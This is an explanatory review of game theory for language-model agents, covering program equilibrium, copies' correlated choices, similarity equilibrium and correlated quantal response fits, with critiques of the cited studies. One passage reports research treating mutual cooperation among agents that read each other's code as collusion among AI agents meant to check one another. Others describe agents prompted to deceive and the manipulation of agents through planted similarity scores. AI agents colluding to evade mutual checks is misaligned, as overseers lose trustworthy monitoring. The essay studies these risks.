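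The inconsistency penalty also applies to agents that are consistent. It sums dᵢⱼ(wᵢ + wⱼ)² over all pairs of groups, where dᵢⱼ is how much the two groups disagree. An agent that speaks only for R never contradicts itself, but its penalty is still 2 + 2 = 4 because R disagrees with P and Q. The finding that middle-of-the-road groups survive best therefore follows partly from this choice of penalty. A penalty of dᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ for each pair would apply only to mixtures, which would fit the stated purpose better, but the payoff would no longer be concave (curved so that any local maximum is a global one), and the equilibrium formula relies on concavity.

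### Programs that read each other

Prompts and targets are usually private, but in 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz asked what happens if players submit programs that can read one another before choosing their moves. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) summarises Tennenholtz's best-known example, a program that cooperates if its opponent is an exact copy and defects otherwise.

If both players in the prisoner's dilemma submit this program, each earns 3. A player that submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching. A set of programs with this property is a *program equilibrium*. Cooperation is stable even in a single round, with no later rounds in which to punish cheating, because a player that changes its program also changes what the other program does. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation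 possible but does not guarantee it.

The exact-copy program is fragile because one extra space in the opponent's code is enough to make it defect. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an alternative called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Here, P is "both programs cooperate". If P is provable, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates and so cooperates itself, which makes P true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and both programs cooperate.

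In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) checked results of this kind by computer for programs that can search only for proofs up to a fixed length. They then simulated populations of eight programs, where those with high payoffs became more common. Every sampled population reached full cooperation when the programs could read each other fully. The researchers count this as a danger when AI agents are supposed to check one another's work, because cooperation between such agents would be collusion.

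### Language models in open-source games

Agents can use readable code only if they understand it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when random strings replaced all the names in the code. This task is easier than predicting two programs that react to each other, because the partner's behaviour never changes.

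The researchers then had copies of Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, write programs to play each other. After every ten-round game, the agents could inspect the opponent's last program and write a new one. The researchers prompted each agent either to maximise its payoff, to do so without deception or exploitation, or to deceive where that would help. The deceptive agents wrote more programs that tried to exploit the opponent, but did not earn much more than their opponents.

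These three objectives are prompts that a player could choose between, so the study also measured a game in which the choice is a prompt. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population was stable if all its agents used the cooperative prompt or if all used the deceptive one. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, plain payoff maximisers displaced both other types.

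It is less clear that readable code caused the cooperation. The programs examined their opponent's code much more in the first game than afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they moved towards simple rules such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. Such rules can sustain cooperation in a repeated game even when the code is hidden. Testing a single-round version, or the same games with hidden code, would separate the effect of readable code from that of repeated play.

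Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini read its partner's program and write the best reply, then revise it using the results. Pairs quickly found the best outcome in three coordination games, including one that pays each player 11 for the best match and −30 for some mismatches. In a more complex task of gathering food on a grid, performance was unstable and fell in later stages. Both players wanted the same outcome, so neither had a reason to cheat. The model read the partner's code but the program it wrote did not, so that program could not defect in response to a change in the partner's code. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to a program that does not read its opponent's code is to defect.

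Players can also exchange strategies written in plain English instead of code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) presents nine strategies as short documents. In each round, Claude Opus 4.6 read two of them and decided whether the first player would share 60 units equally with the second or keep them all. Under the paper's payoff formula, sharing lowers the giver's payoff by 0.68 and raises the receiver's by 3.43. A strategy called Mirror, which shares only with those that would share with it, came first. Always sharing came eighth, and always keeping everything came last.

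Documents do not have to match word for word, so they avoid the weakness of the exact-copy program. But the players now depend on the model that interprets the documents. When two Mirrors meet, their text is consistent with both sharing and taking, and the interpreter chose sharing. Other interpreters mostly made the same choices, GPT-5.6 Sol in 79 of the 81 pairings and Claude Fable 5 in 78. However, there were only nine strategies, and the ranking of each depends on which others are included.

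### Too many prompts, and hidden ones

The most obvious objection to an equilibrium in prompts is that nobody can check it, because a deployer can write almost any text and some untested prompt might always do better. Estimating the payoff of even one combination of prompts can also take many long conversations.

The search for a prompt is harder when small changes in wording can have large effects, because testing a few variants then reveals little about the rest. In the landscape search, adding one sentence changed agents' scores more than any change of network did. Familiar words may also affect the results, which is why Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues labelled the choices with colours. A new version of the model can also change the effect of every prompt.

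Deployers also rarely know their rivals' prompts. This is a much bigger problem for program equilibrium, which depends on each side noticing when the other changes, than for an equilibrium in prompts, where a firm can try several prompts and keep whichever earns most without knowing why it works. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without being detected, the only pure equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Publishing a prompt is therefore not enough to sustain cooperation, since a firm could publish a cooperative prompt and run another. A trusted party would have to confirm which prompt is running.

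Partial information about an opponent can be enough for full cooperation, depending on how much confidence the programs require. Duclaux and colleagues gave programs an imperfect signal of their opponent's identity. When a program required at least 50% confidence that it faced an opponent it would cooperate with, full cooperation became possible once the signal removed 7 or 14% of the uncertainty, depending on the type of signal. At 80% confidence, one type of signal had to remove 48%, and programs that required certainty needed full transparency. These thresholds assume one answer to an open question about the length of proofs. Under the other answer, high transparency still allows full cooperation, but there is no single threshold.

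The size of the prompt space matters less when deployers choose from a short menu, as they often do. A company may have approved five prompts or licensed three models, and a marketplace may offer sellers only a few settings. Glass argues that strategies can only be judged against a limited pool anyway, because for any strategy there is another that recognises it and treats it differently. With ten prompts each, two deployers have 100 combinations to test, which is practical, but five have 100,000. Even a short menu therefore requires a lot of testing in a larger group, unless many of the deployers are interchangeable.

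A menu also has to include every option the players actually have. In the prisoner's dilemma with two prompts, both deployers earned 1.56 only because neither could use a harsher prompt. A marketplace can enforce such a limit if it makes sellers pick one of three settings, but not if it accepts any agent a seller connects. In that case, an equilibrium calculated for the marketplace's suggested prompts could fail as soon as one seller writes its own.

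## Predicting the joint choices of similar models

The choices of two copies of a language model may be linked, like those of programs that read each other, even if neither copy sees the other's code or prompt. If a new version of the model, or a new sentence in a shared prompt, makes one copy more willing to defect, it probably does the same to the other. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its choice while the others keep theirs, but such one-sided changes may be rare among copies.

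Anthropic reported several cases of such conformity in August 2026. When 30 agents running on the same model started together to build a game, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a swarm told to make something impressive, more than half of the agents built either image-rendering programs called ray tracers or compilers that can compile themselves. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, the agents settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards. Anthropic attributes this conformity to the agents sharing a model, a context and the software around the model. It expects agents in real use to vary more, because their contexts will differ and they won't all run on Claude.

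### Matching without a link

Copies can make the same choice even when their choices are statistically independent. Suppose two copies each independently pick Alpha 80% of the time and Beta 20%. They match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but knowing one copy's pick doesn't help predict the other's. Now suppose both copies read the same random message, which names Alpha or Beta with equal probability, and always follow it. Each copy on its own is harder to predict than before, but they match every time. In a Nash equilibrium, players randomise independently, so it could describe the first pair but not the second.

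The 18 identical branch names can be explained without a link between the agents, since a model that chose that name on 60% of its runs would produce it about 18 times in 30. The simultaneous defections may involve a link, because the agents shared a history and could exchange messages, but agents that each followed the same rule, such as "defect near the end", would also defect together. Anthropic does not separate the two explanations.

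Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often similar tendencies alone lead to the same choice. They asked 16 models and 301 people open questions such as "name any city in the world". Some only had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for matching a partner's answer, and some were rewarded for giving a different one. The table shows how often two answers from the same model matched, and how often answers from two people matched.

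| Task | Same model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 14% |
| Match a partner | 72% | 31% |
| Differ from a partner | 27% | 4% |

Each model run was separate and had no shared memory, so all of this matching comes from similar tendencies. The models responded to the reward, but when they were rewarded for giving different answers, they still matched far more often than people did. Gemma 3 27B matched itself 93% of the time in that condition. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed what it wrote about the partner but had little effect on its answers.

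Different models choose less alike than copies of the same model do. When any valid answer was acceptable, pairs of different models gave the same answer 36% of the time on average. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in a prisoner's dilemma and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A prediction about copies of one model therefore may not hold for a group of different models.

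### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

An agent that knows it is playing against a copy of itself may treat its own decision as evidence of what the copy will do. This reasoning is valid under evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory it is not, because the agent's cooperation does not cause the copy to cooperate, and defection still has a higher payoff whatever the copy does.

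Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, turn the evidential view into a solution concept. Suppose both players use strategy s, and each believes that if it switched to s′, the other would switch too with probability b and otherwise stay with s. They are in a *similarity equilibrium* if

u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b·s′ + (1 − b)·s) for every alternative s′,

where u is a player's payoff from its own strategy and the other player's. With b = 0 this is the Nash condition. With b = 1, the players must use whichever shared strategy pays them most.

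In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. A player that leaves mutual cooperation expects b·1 + (1 − b)·3 = 3 − 2b, which is less than 2 when b is above ½. A player that leaves mutual defection expects 2b, which is more than 1 when b is above ½. Cooperation therefore replaces defection as the equilibrium at b = ½. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, full cooperation requires b to be at least ⅔, because below that an agent gains by defecting some of the time.

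Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a score from 0 to 100% for how similar they were to their partner. Six always defected at 0%, always cooperated at 100%, and reached full cooperation between 60 and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at higher scores, and GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout. The switching points are approximate because each condition had only ten answers.

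The model's b is a belief and can be wrong. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the score even when told that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 largely ignored such scores but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Anyone who can write a similarity score into an agent's prompt may therefore be able to make the agent cooperate with a partner that will exploit it.

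A similarity equilibrium also may not exist for values of b between 0 and 1. An agent who thinks causally has no reason to accept the condition, so Kundu and colleagues offer it as a description of how some models reason, without claiming that they ought to reason this way.

### Noisy choices and shared signals

Like Nash equilibrium, the solution concept in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) considers what a player would gain by changing strategy alone. It drops Nash's assumptions that players never make mistakes and that they randomise independently. The first change comes from quantal response equilibrium and the second from correlated equilibrium.

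*Quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, makes better actions more likely but not certain. In its usual form, a player chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(λ·u(a)) / Σ exp(λ·u(a′)),

where u(a) is the action's expected payoff given how the others play and the sum runs over all the player's actions. With λ = 0 every action is equally likely. As λ grows, the player concentrates on its best action. In equilibrium, all the players' probabilities are consistent with one another.

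The game of chicken shows how this works. Two drivers head towards each other and each decides whether to swerve or go straight. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two Nash equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In a third, both randomise. If B swerves with probability p, A expects 6p + 2(1 − p) from swerving and 7p from going straight, and these are equal when p = 2/3. Each driver then earns 14/3, or about 4.67, and they crash one time in nine. In the symmetric quantal response equilibrium, each driver swerves 50% of the time when λ = 0, 57% when λ = 1 and 63% when λ = 5, approaching 67% as λ increases.

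*Correlated equilibrium*, introduced by Robert Aumann in 1974, lets the players follow a shared signal. Suppose a mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability (both swerve, only A swerves, or only B swerves) and privately tells each driver what to do. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so obeying earns 7 and disobeying earns 6. A driver told to swerve knows only that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so obeying earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and disobeying earns (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey, so they never crash, and each earns (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average.

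That signal is one of many that the drivers would obey. If the mediator instead had both swerve half of the time and each of the other two outcomes occur a quarter of the time, each driver would earn 5.25 on average. Correlated equilibrium allows all these signals, so on its own it gives a set of possible outcomes rather than a single forecast. Agents can also have a signal without a mediator. For example, sellers that watch the same public price can condition their own prices on it.

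### How much disobedience to allow

Correlated quantal response equilibrium lets players disobey the signal a little. Let ρ be the probability of each joint outcome. For every player i and every recommended action a, the concept requires that

Σ ρ(a, a₋ᵢ)·[uᵢ(ã, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ γᵢₐ for every alternative ã,

where the sum runs over everything the other players might do. The left side is what player i would gain by playing ã whenever the signal recommends a, counting how often that happens. The right side is the *slack*, the largest such gain the modeller permits. If every slack is zero, this is ordinary correlated equilibrium.

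Many distributions usually satisfy these conditions. Zhao and colleagues choose the one with the most entropy, which is the one closest to treating all outcomes as equally likely. For chicken, the condition that matters is the one for a driver told to go straight, who gains 2 by swerving if the other is also going straight and loses 1 if the other is swerving. If the slack for that recommendation is the same for both drivers, the predictions are:

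| Slack | Both swerve | Only A swerves | Only B swerves | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 28% | 28% | 19% |
| 0.25 or more | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Each choice of slack gives exactly one prediction. At least one distribution always qualifies, because every game of this kind has a Nash equilibrium and every Nash equilibrium satisfies the conditions. Two qualifying distributions cannot tie for the highest entropy, because an even mixture of them would also qualify and would have more entropy than either.

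Maximum entropy is a rule for the modeller, and agents have no reason to follow it. With no slack, it predicts a crash 15% of the time and a payoff of about 4.22 per driver, which is less than in the mixed Nash equilibrium and much less than the 5 that a mediator could arrange. If two agents had a useful signal, one would not expect them to reach this outcome.

The concept also cannot describe copies that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. A shared signal lets the players choose jointly, but the equilibrium conditions still consider what each would gain by deviating alone. A player told to cooperate always gains by disobeying, so these conditions can only move probability away from cooperation, while maximum entropy otherwise spreads it evenly across the four outcomes. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation never gets more than a quarter of the probability, however much slack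 the modeller allows. The same limit applies to ordinary quantal response equilibrium, which never makes cooperation more likely than defection. Neither concept can therefore describe the six models that always cooperated with a partner described as identical.

### Fitting the slack

Theory does not determine how large the slack should be, so Zhao and colleagues estimate it from play. For each candidate set of slacks, a program finds the maximum-entropy prediction and measures how far it is from the observed outcomes using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect fit. A second search looks for the slacks that minimize this divergence. The researchers fit λ for quantal response equilibrium to the same data in the same way.

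The main dataset has 201,600 individual decisions from six OpenAI models. The paper's main text calls them GPT-5.x deployments, but its appendix lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and a mini version of each. The models played twelve two-player, two-action games that Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura had previously used with people. A separate game had three players with three actions each. The table gives the average divergence.

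| Players | Outcome distributions | Correlated quantal response | Quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 12 | 0.0040 | 0.0093 |
| Two models | 432 | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| A person and a model (constructed) | 144 | 0.100 | 0.089 |
| Three models | 56 | 0.495 | 0.632 |

The new concept fits better in three of the four rows, although its lead for pairs of models is only 3%. Both concepts fit the models far worse than they fit people. A divergence of 0.235 means that the predicted probability of an observed outcome was typically about 21% below its actual frequency, compared with 0.4% below for a divergence of 0.004.

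The paper prominently displays a comparison of 49 pairings in which the new concept has a larger lead, 0.082. All 49 come from one of the twelve games, with the six models and the human population taking each role in turn. For pairs of models, that game favoured the new concept most. The game with the second-largest lead is strategically the same game with constants added to the payoffs. Without these two games, the older concept has the lower average divergence, by about 0.006, and it has the lower average in seven of the twelve games. The new concept's overall lead for pairs of models therefore depends on one strategic situation.

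Seven further two-player games had three, five or seven actions per player. Zhao and colleagues count 111 of 147 comparisons in favour of the new concept, 24 in favour of quantal response equilibrium and 12 as undecided. That count is unreliable for two of the games, where the average divergence for quantal response equilibrium is 10.6 and 7.4. Setting λ to zero predicts that all outcomes are equally likely, and the divergence from that prediction can never exceed the logarithm of the number of outcomes, which is 2.2 for the first game and 3.2 for the second. A search that could choose λ = 0 should never have done worse than this, so something went wrong in the fitting or the scoring. Without those two games, the new concept still leads by 75 comparisons to 18, but its average advantage shrinks from 2.35 to 0.06.

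The three-player result is the most consistent, because the new concept fits better for all 56 combinations of models. But every combination played the same game, and the prompt showed each model only its own payoffs. The models could not have worked out what the others had reason to do, so a good fit here is not evidence that they reached an equilibrium.

### More slack than data

Signals aside, the new concept has an advantage over quantal response equilibrium because it has more adjustable parameters. In a game with two players and two actions each, it has four slacks, one for each action of each player, while quantal response equilibrium has only λ. The data are four outcome frequencies that add up to 1, so only three can vary freely. Having more parameters than free data points would normally guarantee a perfect fit. The entropy rule prevents this, but the comparison still favors the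 new concept.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a version with one slack for all players and actions, which gives it the same number of parameters as quantal response equilibrium. Its average divergence on the human games was 0.0072, still lower than the 0.0093 for quantal response equilibrium. About 40% of the improvement on these games therefore remains with a single slack, and the other 60% comes from the extra slacks.

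All of these figures measure how well each concept describes the data it was fitted to, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Flexible models tend to do better on such data than on new data. Forecasting would mean estimating the slack from some games, or from some pairs of models, and using it to predict others. The slacks for one game are of little use in predicting the next unless they follow a pattern, and Zhao and colleagues don't test whether they do.

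### Were any choices linked?

The reason to prefer a correlated concept is that agents' choices may depend on one another, but the experiment with language models gave them almost no way to do so. Every decision came from a separate request with no memory. The prompt specified simultaneous choices, did not identify the opponent's model and contained no public signal. Zhao and colleagues assembled some of the pairs afterwards from independently collected decisions.

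Under those conditions, two copies will often choose the same action only if they have similar tendencies, as Ballestero's models did. Apart from chance, any link between their choices would have to come from something that varied from match to match and affected both players, such as the order of the action labels. The paper does not report a test for such a link.

A simple baseline would have made this visible. It would multiply the frequencies with which two models each pick their first action to predict their joint choices, without using payoffs. If the choices are independent, the divergence should typically be about 1/(2 × 200) = 0.0025, because each distribution contains 200 pairs of choices. The new concept's divergence was 0.235, about a hundred times larger, even though it had twice as many adjustable numbers.

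No person played against a model either. Zhao and colleagues constructed the human–AI distributions by multiplying the frequencies of human choices by those of the models, so human and model choices are independent in them. They suggest that the older concept did better on these distributions because it assumes independence. But the models' choices against one another were also independent or very nearly so, and the new concept did better on those. Independence therefore cannot explain the difference, which may instead depend on which frequencies each concept can predict in a given game.

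Players' choices are more likely to depend on each other in the human games, since groups of eight people played one another for 200 rounds and could adapt. But pooling data across groups can also make independent choices look dependent. If both sides mostly choose their first action in one group and their second in another, their choices will be strongly correlated in the combined data even if nobody in either group responded to anyone.

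### What a fitted rationality parameter means

Researchers often read λ as a measure of how rational a player is. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) examined this practice in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, using 1,855 interactions among seven models, and retracted several of their own earlier claims.

One problem is that the fitted λ depends on the units of the payoffs. The formula multiplies λ by payoffs, so writing the same game in cents instead of dollars divides the fitted λ by 100. Another problem is temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model samples its text. Raising the temperature makes choices more random, as does lowering λ, so it is impossible to separate the two effects from choices alone. Zhao and colleagues rescale payoffs before fitting the slack, which solves the problem of units but not of temperature.

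In the audit's main game, a bluffing game, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least that high, and decides which of the other player's claims to challenge. GPT-4o-mini had the highest fitted λ, 1.11, and bluffed least, in 11% of the cases where its number was 3 or lower. At the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated, a player bluffs in two thirds of those cases. The fit also used simplified payoffs instead of the real ones, so a high λ did not even mean that the model responded sharply to the game it was playing.

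The bluffing rate depended on wording. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini played against itself and bluffed 8% of the time under the original description and 65 to 67% under two plainer ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near 59% under all three. Scaling payoffs can also affect models in opposite ways. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) multiplied every payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 0.1 or 10. GPT-4o defected more when the stakes were small, while Mistral Large defected more when they were large. In a single round, a player with a fixed λ would defect more as the stakes rose, so a fixed λ could at best describe Mistral Large.

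Some of the original findings came from missing answers. Kimi K2 often used up its 1,024-token limit on hidden reasoning and returned no answer, so the software recorded a default move. In the prisoner's dilemma the default was defection, and these defaults made up 78% of Kimi K2's recorded moves. They led to a λ of 1.10 and the claim that the model timed its betrayals well, both of which Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew.

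For the models with valid answers, they also predicted choices in the bluffing game that had not been used for fitting, a kind of test missing from the work on correlated equilibrium. A fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted these choices as well as or better than every equilibrium they tried, including quantal response. Counting a familiar model's past choices may be enough to forecast what it will do in a familiar game.

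An equilibrium concept would be more useful where there is no record of past choices, as in a new game or after a change in the payoffs. To test correlated equilibrium in these cases, an experimenter could show both agents the same random signal in half of the matches and separate signals in the rest. If their choices are linked only when they share a signal, the signal is causing the link. The experimenter could then use the slack fitted in those matches to predict play in games the agents have not yet seen, and compare these predictions with those based on λ and on a simple count of past choices.
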